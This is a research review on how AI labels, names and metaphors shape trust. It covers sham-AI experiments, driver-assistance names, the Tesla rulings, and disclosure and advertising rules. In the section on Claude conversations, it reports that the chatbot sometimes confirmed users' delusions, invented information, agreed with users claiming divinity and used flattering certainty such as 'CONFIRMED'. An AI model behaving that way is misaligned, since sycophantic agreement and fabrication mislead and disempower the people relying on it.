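Other experiments suggest the exact label matters. Leffrang and Mueller (2023), in *AI Washing*, ran two online experiments in which people estimated quantities with advice and had an incentive to do well. Labels that suggested greater expertise made people take more advice from humans. The researchers found no such effect for algorithms, although the labels changed what people said about them. Chu and colleagues found the opposite, a change in behaviour but not in perceptions. The students in the interview experiment had nothing to lose by agreeing with the AI, which may explain why they were easier to sway.

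A label can also change behaviour without praising an algorithm's current ability. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies with 1,167 people on financial and medical tasks. People used an algorithm more when it had a "learning" label, which suggested that its predictions would improve. The researchers regarded the increase as a benefit, because algorithms often predict better than people do. If the algorithm does improve, the label is true and reduces undertrust.

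### Help that does not exist

When people use a working system, both the system and its description affect them. Researchers can separate these effects with sham AI, which is like a sugar pill in a medical trial. They describe an AI that will help with a task, ask people how well they expect to do, give them the task without any help, and ask how they think they did. If people expect to do better with the AI, the description or the word "AI" must be responsible.

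Kosch and colleagues used this method in two online experiments in which people unscrambled letters to form words. For the first, they recruited 369 people and analysed data from 255. Most of those excluded had misunderstood the instructions. Everyone read about three versions of the test and then learned which one they would get. One version offered no help, and another followed a simple rule that gave easier puzzles after mistakes. In the third, an AI supposedly used people's webcams to estimate their stress from their heart rate and facial expressions, and adjusted the difficulty to suit them. In reality, everyone solved the same 20 puzzles in random order, and the webcams recorded nothing.

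People who expected the simple rule had higher expectations of their own performance than people who expected no help (p = .001). The webcam story did not raise expectations significantly (p = .086), though the data were too weak to rule out an effect. This pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if a mysterious, sophisticated AI impressed people most. None of the puzzles adapted to anyone, but afterwards people in both supposedly adaptive groups agreed more strongly that the puzzles had adapted to them (4.30 out of 7 for the simple rule and 4.00 for the webcam, against 3.54 for no help).

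In the second experiment, each person solved 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it, in random order. Kosch and colleagues recruited 100 people and analysed data from 75. This time the story worked. Before each set, people predicted how many puzzles they would solve:

| | Predicted, out of 40 | Solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| With the sham AI | 24.4 | 24.5 |
| Without it | 21.1 | 24.3 |

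People expected to solve 3.3 more puzzles with the AI than without it, but they solved only 0.2 more. The margin of error on the actual difference is about 2.3 puzzles, so the experiment rules out a benefit as large as they expected. On average, they predicted their scores with the sham AI almost exactly, but they underestimated how well they would do without it. Someone who makes that mistake in real life might pay for a useless product and credit it with her own ability.

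Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected a larger benefit from the AI tended to do relatively better when they thought it was on (r = 0.28). They suggest that belief might improve performance. Alternatively, people who improved with practice may have noticed their improvement and expected it to continue. If they did the AI condition second, they would have predicted a larger benefit from the AI and also done better when they thought it was on.

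### Warnings about the AI

*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) tested in a laboratory with 64 people whether a warning lowers expectations of an AI, just as praise might raise them. Participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and had to choose which of two letters it was. For half of the 400 trials, a screen indicated that an AI was active and was adjusting the task to their stress, which electrodes on their fingers supposedly measured. For the other half, it indicated that the AI was off, though no AI was used in either half.

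Some people read that the system had improved performance and was "cutting-edge", "reliable" and "safe". Others read that it had worsened performance and increased stress, and that it was "unreliable" and "risky". Overall, people expected to do better with the AI, and the researchers could not detect a difference between the two descriptions. They call this expectation an "AI performance bias".

The data are also compatible with a sizeable effect of the warning. The estimated gap between the groups was about half a point on a 7-point scale, with a plausible range from roughly zero to a full point. The published coefficients imply that the gap grew after people did the task. Beforehand, people who had read the warning rated their prospects with the AI about 0.6 points above neutral, and people who had read the praise rated theirs about 0.8 points above. Afterwards, the ratings were 0.1 points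 below neutral for the warning group and 0.7 points above for the praise group. This change may be due to chance, but people who had read the warning also agreed less that the AI had made the task easier (3.36 against 4.19 out of 7). A warning may therefore affect how people interpret their experience more than what they expect beforehand.

Kloft and colleagues then ran an online experiment in which all 90 people read the warning. Of these, 46 had to answer every question about it correctly before continuing, while the other 44 could continue regardless of their answers. Both groups said what they expected from the AI but did not do the task.

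| Expectation | Understanding not enforced | Understanding enforced | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance with the AI (1 to 7) | 5.11 | 4.59 | 4 |
| Speed with the AI (0 to 100) | 70 | 61 | 50 |
| Extra letters right with the AI, out of 200 | 20 | 3 | 0 |

Making people understand the warning removed about half of their optimism about overall performance and nearly all of their optimism about accuracy. The paper emphasises the optimism that remained, but the result also suggests that warnings fail partly because people don't take them in, which is easier to address than a fixed belief in AI.

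The remaining optimism is puzzling, since these people had just shown that they understood the warning. People may find it hard to imagine why anyone would build an assistant that makes its users perform worse. Out of their 180 comments, 64 described AI as a helpful assistant and 27 expressed general trust in it, while only 13 suggested that it would get in the way.

People also seem readier to believe good things about an AI's motives than bad ones. *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in the experiment on a mental health chatbot's supposed motives, 88% of the people told it was caring believed this, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative did. These claims were about motives rather than superior ability, but in both experiments many people kept a favourable view of the AI after the researchers had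 told them something bad about it.

In Kloft and colleagues' laboratory experiment, people did very slightly better when they thought the AI was on. They responded 7 thousandths of a second faster, and their accuracy was 90.1% instead of 89.4%. However, the improvement appeared whether or not people later said they had believed in the AI. That would be odd if belief caused the improvement, although people may not accurately remember what they believed before they learned of the deception.

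### More elaborate claims and greater risks

Companies sometimes advertise a product as AI when the AI does little, a practice known as AI washing. For example, some computer mice sold as "AI-assisted" only have a button that opens a chatbot. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) tested whether such claims affect users, and whether elaborate claims affect them more. They asked 28 students to click on targets with an ordinary office mouse under three descriptions. The mouse was described as having no AI, an AI that predicted and smoothed its movements, or an AI that also used heart rate and sweat readings from a sensor under the student's other hand. The researchers also staged a small setup error to make the system more convincing. None of the students suspected the deception, even when asked about it directly.

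Students rated how well they expected to do with each version compared with the others, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings averaged 3.61 for the ordinary mouse, 5.57 for the predictive AI and 5.64 for the AI with the sensor. Calling the mouse AI-assisted raised expectations by about 2 points. Adding the sensor raised them by only another 0.07, with a margin of error of about half a point.

Their combined score for speed and accuracy was about 1% higher with the supposed AI, and none of the performance differences were significant. Their ratings of how easy the mouse was to use did not improve either. Some students still described the AI mouse as "smoother" or "faster" in interviews, and one liked not having to make such large hand movements. People can therefore sincerely praise a product even if it does nothing.

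The question about expectations was partly leading, because people who are told that one mouse has help and another has none will naturally score the one with help higher when asked to compare them. In the word-puzzle experiments, the webcam story also had a clearer effect when each person compared both versions. Advertisements seldom include such a direct comparison, so their effect on expectations could be smaller.

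Belief in sham AI could be dangerous if it led people to take risks. For example, a worker who wrongly thinks a powered exoskeleton is supporting her might lift a load she can't hold. In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) looked for such an effect in a card game, with data from 27 people. Players turned over cards one at a time, winning points from most of them but losing many more if they hit a loss card. At the start of each round they saw where the loss cards were, then the computer shuffled the cards too fast for anyone to follow.

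Players wore a cap of electrodes. For half of the game, they believed that an AI was reading their brain activity and playing inaudible sounds to help them track the cards. They expected to score 480 points with this help and 347 without it. The cap only recorded brain activity, and the researchers had rigged the game so that tracking the cards could make no difference.

There was no clear overall increase in risk-taking, although the paper's subtitle refers to one. Players turned over about 0.8 more cards per round, out of 27, when they thought the AI was on, with a plausible range of 0.4 fewer to 2 more. Villa and colleagues did find that the more a player expected to gain from the AI, the more cards they turned over when it was supposedly on. The researchers did not randomly assign these expectations, so some other trait may explain the link. For instance, people who are easily excited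 by new gadgets might both predict high scores and play more boldly when they think a gadget is helping them.

The table compares what people expected from sham AI with what they got.

| Task | People analysed | Expected advantage | Measured advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles, second experiment | 75 | 3.3 more puzzles out of 40 | 0.2 more |
| Recognizing letters | 64 (58 for performance) | 13 more letters out of 200 | About 1 more |
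| Clicking on targets | 28 | 2 points on a 7-point scale | About 1% better |
| Card game | 27 | 134 more points | None possible, because the game was rigged |

These results are good evidence of overtrust, since people expected help from systems that gave none. They are not evidence of overreliance, because this kind of sham AI gives no answers for people to rely on. They also don't show that the effect is specific to AI. None of the experiments compared sham AI with sham help from a person, and in the first word-puzzle experiment a simple rule raised expectations at least as clearly as a sophisticated AI did. People may expect help from anything they are told is there to help them.

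### The effect of the word "AI"

The sham experiments raise a problem for measuring the effect of superlatives. A typical test compares a boastful description of an AI with a modest one, but both groups know they are dealing with AI. If the word "AI" has already raised their expectations, either description may do little to change them. An experiment could then find no difference between the descriptions even though both groups overtrusted the system.

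The mouse experiment fits this account, because the bare claim of AI assistance produced nearly all of the effect. It is not a direct test, though, because the more elaborate description added a sensor and did not say that the AI was better than anything else. The interview experiment counts against a strong version of the account, because both groups read about an AI and the words "basic" and "advanced" still changed how far students followed it. The online experiment with a warning also suggests that critical wording can remove much of people's optimism when they have to understand the wording.

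The word "AI" doesn't always raise expectations either. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed people identical medical advice and said it came from either a doctor, an AI, or an AI supervised by a doctor. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when AI was involved, and were less willing to follow it. Von Felten and colleagues cite another experiment in which people thought a system was more complex and competent when it was called "AI" rather than a "computer", but for some uses they thought it was less fair and trusted it less.

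These findings may differ because people were comparing AI with different things. The sham experiments compared it with no help at all, which makes almost any assistant seem useful, while the medical experiments compared it with a doctor. The same person might expect an AI to help her with puzzles and still prefer a doctor's advice about her heart. Calling a product "AI" may therefore increase trust if customers would otherwise do the task alone, and reduce it if they would otherwise ask an expert. A claim to outperform experts may have a larger effect on the second group, because they are more reluctant to rely on AI.

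An executive order of September 29, 2026 told US federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), the order did not change the legal definition. An agency that uses AI to sort letters would therefore call it by a term researchers usually reserve for systems far more capable than any human. Like the names of driver-assistance products, the term suggests an ability the system may not have.

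No one appears to have published a measurement of how the new name affects the public, and its effect is hard to predict from experiments on other labels. The name may raise expectations, as "advanced" seems to have done, or add little to what people already associate with AI. It could also lose its effect if agencies apply it to every program, or prompt distrust in people who dislike the administration. To test whether the name affects reliance, researchers could send people the same benefit decision containing a known error, vary whether the letter attributes it to a computer program, AI or Super Intelligence, and compare the share of people who challenge the error under each name.

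## Evidence from real use: driver-assistance names and chatbot conversations

With driver-assistance systems, researchers can study whether a product's name affects both what drivers believe and what they do on the road. At Level 2 of the engineering scale for driving automation, a car can both steer within its lane and control its speed simultaneously, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any moment. A driver who thinks such a car can drive itself overtrusts it. Overreliance is acting on that belief, for example by not correcting the car when it drifts towards a barrier.

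A Tesla owner may stop watching the road because they took the name "Autopilot" literally, because they had driven for months without a problem, or because they already trusted technology, which may be why they bought the car. Researchers can separate the effect of the name from the other causes by randomly assigning people to see different names for the same system.

### What drivers think the names mean

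*What's In A Name?* (2018), from the motoring organisation AAA, reports a survey in which 40% of Americans expected systems with names such as Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive a car by themselves. AAA also tested such systems and found that poor lane markings, unusual traffic patterns and stationary vehicles could cause them serious problems. The 40% figure can't show how much the names contributed to people's expectations, because some people may expect any car that steers itself to need no driver.

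*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) compared the names of five Level 2 driver-assistance systems. It used a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. Interviewers asked each driver about two of the systems, chosen at random, and gave only their names. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of those asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names, which included Super Cruise and Traffic Jam Assist. More people also thought each of the other behaviours in the survey was safe with Autopilot than with any other system. For example, 6% thought they could safely take a nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

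About 800 people answered questions about each name, so the margin of error on the 15-point gap is roughly 5 points. The answers also didn't match what the systems could do. Super Cruise was the only one of the five that didn't warn drivers when it failed to detect their hands on the wheel, because it used a camera to check where they were looking. But fewer people thought it was safe to let go of the wheel with Super Cruise than with Autopilot.

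Because interviewers chose the names at random, the word "Autopilot" must have caused the difference in answers, whether through its meaning or its fame. Interviewers did not mention Tesla, but some drivers probably recognised its product and remembered what they had heard about it. Modest names did not prevent overtrust, since as many as a third of people thought it safe to let go of the wheel under at least one of the other names. Most of the drivers were guessing, because few had any experience with a Level 2 system.

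### One car with two names

In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) invented two names for the same system so that a well-known name would not affect the results. They recruited 90 drivers from the Washington, D.C. area who had never driven a car with Level 2 automation. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that emphasised the system's capabilities and convenience. The other half learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both sets of materials were accurate and included the important safety information.

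Nearly everyone understood that they had to pay attention all the time. They differed in what else they believed, as examples from AAA's *New Research Shows Automaker Marketing May Lead to Overconfidence* show:

| Belief about the system | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
| It would make me more comfortable eating while driving | 65% | 27% |
| It would make me more comfortable using a handheld phone | 45% | 13% |
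| It can act to avoid a car that steers into it from the side | 42% | 4% |
| It can slow down by itself on a tight curve | 56% | 27% |

With about 45 people in each group, the margin of error on each gap is between 15 and 20 points. AAA also picked these examples for a press release, so other gaps may have been smaller. Still, about two in five people in the AutonoDrive group believed the system could respond to a car steering in from the side, even though all the training materials included an explicit warning that it could not.

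Participants then drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise for about 31 miles on a highway, with a researcher in the passenger seat. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which published the study, the AutonoDrive group spent more time with their hands away from the wheel and their feet away from the pedals. At one point the system unexpectedly handed control back to the driver, and people in the AutonoDrive group were more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond. A car at 60 miles per hour travels more than 130 metres in five seconds.

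The slow responses are better evidence of overreliance than where people put their hands, because Super Cruise doesn't require drivers to hold the wheel. Drivers can also respond slowly because they don't notice that anything has changed. In a separate IIHS study, 80 people watched videos of a Mercedes-Benz dashboard, and most struggled to understand what was happening when the system hadn't yet detected a vehicle ahead. But an unclear display can't explain the difference between the AutonoDrive and DriveAssist groups, because both used the same car.

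The experiment therefore shows that a description can affect behaviour as well as belief. It doesn't show that the name alone can, because the researchers changed the name and the emphasis of the training together. According to AAA, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. That suggests the name affected how capable the system sounded, but many participants recognised the exaggeration. To isolate the name's effect, researchers would need two more groups, one given the cautious training under the name AutonoDrive and one given the enthusiastic training under the name DriveAssist.

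Singer and Jenness also describe a 2018 German experiment in which a text affected safety more directly. The researchers gave people introductory materials that either promoted or lowered trust in a more advanced system, then put them in a driving simulator. People who had read the trust-promoting version looked away from the road for longer, which was not in itself a mistake because the system let drivers look away until it signalled them to take over. But they were also less likely to step in when the car's behaviour was questionable, and in an emergency they took over more slowly and were more likely to crash.

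### The effect of a smooth drive

Everyone in the AutonoDrive experiment drove the same car, so differences in how smoothly it drove can't explain the gap between the groups. But the drive affected both groups. In some cases, people came away more confident that the system could handle a hazard, even one beyond its abilities. Half an hour on a highway gives a driver plenty of evidence that the car can stay in its lane, but doesn't show what it would do if a construction worker stood in the road.

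Seeing the system work may have had a similar effect. Some participants learned about it from a printed guide or a video, while others watched a researcher demonstrate it on the road. The demonstration group kept their hands and feet off the controls the longest and were the least likely to respond promptly when the system handed back control. This group included people who had learned about DriveAssist, so the effect didn't require boastful wording.

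Two earlier studies that Singer and Jenness summarise suggest when experience corrects an exaggerated description. Both concerned adaptive cruise control, which controls a car's speed but does not steer. In the first, 51 people read an accurate, overstated or understated account of the system and then used it in a simulator three times over six weeks. The group that read the overstated account trusted the system less after each drive and ended with the lowest trust of the three groups. In the second, 15 people drove a real car ten times over two months. Their trust grew, then levelled off after about three and a half hours of driving, and they tended to forget limitations they had learned about but never encountered.

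Experience seems to correct an exaggeration only when drivers meet a failure that contradicts it. Drivers will soon learn to be careful with a system that fails once an hour, but they may keep a false belief about one that fails once in two years until that failure happens. An exaggerated name can therefore do harm for longer when the system is more reliable.

### Crashes and owners

In a 2017 report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, named overreliance on automation as a factor in a fatal crash. Separately, board member Christopher Hart worried that the word "autopilot" could make drivers think the system was handling everything and that they could ignore the road. IIHS lists three Tesla crashes between 2016 and 2019, two in Florida and one in California, in which Autopilot was on and the car had not detected the driver's hands on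 the wheel. Tesla clearly stated in its manual that drivers had to keep hold of the wheel.

Investigators can establish that a driver wasn't steering, but seldom why. To measure the effect of a system's name from crash records, they would need similar drivers using the same system under a different name, and no such group existed. Systems sold under other names worked differently. In 2020, for example, Autopilot could change lanes when the driver pressed a button, while drivers using Super Cruise had to change lanes themselves.

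Tesla's customers had also chosen the car. In a 2020 AAA survey that Singer and Jenness cite, only 12% of Americans said they would trust a vehicle to drive itself with them inside. People who pay for a system called Autopilot probably already trust automation more than most Americans do. If so, part of the name's effect may come from attracting these buyers, even if it doesn't change how any one of them drives. That would still matter for safety, because more drivers would be inclined to look away.

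### The California case against Tesla

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) objected to Tesla's names for its driver-assistance features without having to determine how much the names affected people's driving. The DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) describes the case, which concerned marketing from May 2021 onwards, mostly on Tesla's website. Tesla had used the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and had written that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV argued that this suggested the cars could drive themselves, which they could not.

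After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge concluded that "Autopilot" was misleading and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. In December the DMV adopted the judge's findings but softened the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name. On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in the state and would keep its dealer licence. Tesla had already changed the other term to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

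Customers who sued Tesla over its self-driving claims have had less success. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian customers sue as a group. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the court did so because nothing proved that all of them had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The ruling did not decide whether the statement was true.

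Researchers face the same difficulty as those customers, because someone who never read a claim can't have been misled by it, and records of real use seldom show who read what. However, the DMV's decision lets researchers compare how often new owners in California and in other states ignore the car's warnings to hold the wheel, before and after Tesla dropped the name. The cars would be the same in every state, but many buyers would still know the old name from the news.

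### The metaphors people choose for AI

The largest studies of how people see and use chatbots record how people describe AI or behave towards it, but not what companies told them about it, so it is harder to tell whether a framing produced their trust. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, recruited about 12,900 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 and asked them to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". They used software to group the 11,790 usable answers by meaning, then refined the groups by hand into 20 common metaphors. The table shows nine of them.

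| Metaphor | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Genie, wizard or fortune teller | 4% | No clear change |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | Rose |
| God | 1% | Rose |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

Genies, gods and characters from folklore together made up about 6% of the answers. People choosing their own comparison therefore describe AI as magical less often than critics' attention to that view might suggest. They may still agree that AI seems magical when researchers suggest the idea, as Tully and colleagues did in their questionnaire.

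Cheng and colleagues also scored how humanlike each answer made AI seem. They had a language model estimate how likely the word "AI" in a sentence was to be replaced by "he" or "she", and how likely by "it":

score = log [P("he" or "she") ÷ P("it")]

"AI is a teacher" scores above zero because "He is a teacher" is more probable than "It is a teacher". The score reflects what people compare AI with, not whether they believe it is human. Unflattering comparisons, such as calling AI a thief, can also be humanlike.

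Over the period, the share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34%. The average warmth of the metaphors, measured by how close their meaning was to words such as "friendly", rose by 41%. Competence, measured the same way, fell by 8%. People came to describe AI as friendlier but slightly less competent, which we wouldn't expect if superlative advertising had shaped their views.

Some of the change may reflect who took part. The share of white participants fell from 74% in the first month to 63% in the last, and participants who were not white gave metaphors that were warmer, more humanlike and scored higher on competence. This change in the sample can't explain the fall in competence, because it would have raised the scores.

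### Which metaphors went with trust

Participants also rated whether AI would be accurate, safe and good for most people, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a measure of trust. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how often people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors raised this to 15%, and adding the scores for humanlikeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21%. How often people used AI was the strongest single predictor. Warmth and competence were close behind, and humanlikeness was a weaker predictor.

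People who compared AI to a god or a brain trusted it more, and people who compared it to a thief trusted it less. Comparisons to a genie were more than three times as common as comparisons to a god, but they were not among those most closely linked to trust. One participant chose the genie because it "can create positive and negative things". As in Tully and colleagues' findings, people can see AI as magical without having confidence in it.

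Cheng and colleagues suggest that thinking of AI as a "tool" may be more accurate than thinking of it as a "genie" or "god", and they advise designers to be careful with figurative language. They also say their data can't show whether such comparisons cause trust. People who already trust AI will naturally choose flattering comparisons for it, and using AI every day may lead people to both the trust and the comparison.

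The metaphor and the trust rating may even express the same opinion. A participant who wrote that AI is like a professor "because it always has the answer" had already called it accurate before being asked. Everyone also wrote their metaphor before rating their trust, so calling AI a friend or a thief may have influenced their ratings. Researchers could test this by asking half the participants about trust first.

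### Users who treat Claude as an authority

Records of conversations come closer to behaviour than metaphors do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a chatbot leads people towards false beliefs, or towards judgments and actions that don't fit their own values. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They also measured "authority projection", in which users treat the chatbot as an authority above themselves. Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work, published these rates:

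| Feature of the conversation | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| The user systematically hands over moral judgments | 1 in 2,100 |
| The user hands over many decisions across their life | 1 in 6,000 |
| The user treats Claude as a sovereign or divine authority | 1 in 3,900 |

To protect privacy, another version of Claude rated the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. This standard is loose for rare events, because a "severe" rating counts as close even when a person would have chosen "moderate". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

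The figure for authority includes some conversations that clearly don't belong. The researchers sorted 539 conversations by the role the user gave Claude, and the most common role was an expert or mentor. In the next most common group, users made Claude call them "Master", which is the reverse of what the researchers were looking for. Other conversations were role play. The ratings were also oddly distributed, with severe cases (1 in 3,900) about twice as common as moderate ones (roughly 1 in 8,500). A conspicuous word such as "Master" may have led to the highest rating whether or not the user meant it.

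Even so, some users gave up their own judgment, asking permission for routine decisions and telling Claude that it knew better than they did. Disempowerment potential was more common in conversations where users treated Claude as an authority. Where that potential was at least moderate, treating Claude as an authority and emotional attachment were the factors most strongly associated with signs that users had adopted a false belief or acted against their values.

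Such signs were rare. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and to have acted in ways that didn't fit their values in about 1 in 5,600. Some sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These rates are probably underestimates, because the researchers could count a regret only if the user returned to the same conversation to express it.

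Deference can be reasonable, as when patients defer to doctors. Sharma and colleagues count it as disempowering only if it distorts a person's beliefs, judgments or actions. They didn't check Claude's advice against correct answers, as experimenters who plant errors can, so their rates don't measure overreliance.

Anthropic concludes that Claude does not push users in a particular direction and that people are "voluntarily ceding" their judgment. Users did often ask for verdicts and instructions, and they seldom argued with the result. But the company has an interest in that conclusion, and the researchers' evidence also points to Claude's own conduct. When Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality, it most often did so through flattering agreement, with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain", which may well fully convince someone who was only half convinced before.

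In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, but not when they had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Disempowerment potential also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, but the mix of users leaving ratings may have changed.

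None of this shows how much framing contributed to users' trust. When a user calls Claude "Master", the user has chosen the framing, so trust or a taste for role play probably came first. But someone might have started to see Claude as an authority after reading that AI outperforms doctors, and the transcript wouldn't show that.

### Chatbots as gods and prophets

A few users treated Claude as a religious or supernatural authority and addressed it as "goddess" or "Lord". Others accepted its tarot readings, astrology and psychic predictions as guidance on money, health and relationships. A third group said they themselves were prophets, shamans or God, and Claude agreed. These users believed in their own divinity more than in Claude's, but still looked to it for confirmation.

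These cases are good evidence that people sometimes defer to chatbots in this way. Sharma and colleagues also cite work that links long conversations with chatbots to delusions and real harm. But individual cases from transcripts, doctors or journalists can't show how common such deference is, because people report striking cases and not ordinary conversations.

Chatbots are used so heavily that even rare behaviour can produce many cases. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. If 1 in 3,900 involved severe authority projection, there would be about 26,000 such conversations daily. If only one in a thousand of those involved sincere worship, that would be 26 a day, or more than 9,000 a year. Journalists could therefore find a new case every week whether the behaviour was becoming more common or less common.

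The Claude data give a rough upper limit on the rate for one product in one week. The researchers sorted 539 conversations by role, or about 1 in 2,800, and spiritual roles were among the less common. This rate is per conversation, not per person. One devoted user could account for dozens of these conversations, while another might express the same belief only to friends.

The survey of metaphors doesn't provide the missing evidence either. The 141 people who compared AI to a god had been asked for a metaphor, and one of them described a deity that lacks "empathy and morality", which is more critical than reverent.

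The cause is even harder to establish than the rate. A person who calls a chatbot "Lord" may have had religious delusions before opening it, may have come to the idea through weeks of flattering replies, or may have read that AI would soon know everything. Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't see what the user had believed a month earlier. Many users in distress turned to Claude during bereavement, illness or isolation, any of which could make a person more likely both to seek a higher authority and to spend the night talking to a chatbot.

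## Disclosure and advertising rules

California acted against Tesla because the company's advertising gave buyers a false idea of what its cars could do. Other rules on AI address other false beliefs, and a rule can prevent overtrust only if it corrects the belief that causes the overtrust.

| Type of rule | False belief | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity notice | "I'm talking to a person" | A label on a shop's chatbot that tells customers it is AI |
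| Claim rule | "It's as good as a lawyer" | An order to stop advertising an ability without evidence |
| Limitation notice | "It doesn't make mistakes" | "AI can make mistakes" below a chat window |
| Design rule | "It cares about me" | A ban on flattering users until they become dependent |

Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash may hold any of the last three beliefs while knowing that no person is typing the replies.

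### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that users know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the duty is meant to help people avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. Under the guidelines, one prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but a line in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant" is not. The Commission also expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice, financial advice and AI companions.

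Providers can skip the notice if the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission interprets this exception narrowly, but one of its examples is a diagnostic system that only trained health professionals use. Those professionals know they are using software but could still accept a wrong diagnosis from it. The Act's separate duty of human oversight is more relevant to that risk.

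Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), providers of systems on the market before August had until 2 December to comply. The marks help people trace where a picture or text came from, but they don't show whether an answer is correct.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, is narrower. It covers only companion chatbots, which give humanlike replies and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human, and must always disclose this to users they know are minors. At least every three hours, they must also remind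 those minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier draft of the law that would have required the three-hour reminders for all users. Under the final text, an adult who uses a companion chatbot that is openly artificial may never see a notice. The law firm Skadden's briefing *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply the reasonable-person test and suggests companies may want to give the notice anyway.

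China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must tell users that they are interacting with AI. If a user shows signs of dependence, providers must also display pop-up reminders that the content is AI-generated and, after every two consecutive hours of use, tell the user how long they have been using the service.

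Reis, Reis and Kunde's experiment on medical advice suggests that identity notices can change trust when people would otherwise assume they were dealing with a person. A notice could therefore affect how much customers trust a helpdesk chatbot that they would otherwise mistake for an employee.

Someone who opens ChatGPT learns nothing from a notice that it is an AI. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*, argue strongly against describing AI in human terms, though they accept that most adults who use these systems know they aren't communicating with a person. But Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) cites research showing that people apply the social habits they use with one another even to software they know is software.

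An identity notice also cannot correct magical or superlative framing, because both are beliefs about AI. Someone who thinks AI can predict share prices will not doubt a forecast just because it is labelled "AI". The label might even increase their trust, since people in the experiments with sham AI often expected to do better when they thought an AI was helping them.

### Requiring evidence for claims

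DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online legal service that it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused it of deceiving customers. According to the FTC's complaint, the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its output. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The FTC's order, made final in February 2025, bars the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence for the claim.

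The phrase "robot lawyer" is both humanlike and superlative, and a company could defend it as a figure of speech. The FTC treated it as a performance claim, which anyone could test by giving the software and lawyers the same legal tasks. The agency did not have to prove that customers had relied on bad documents or determine how the word "robot" had made them feel. This approach would be hard to use against a photo app's "magic" button, because a regulator could measure only whether it removes strangers from photos.

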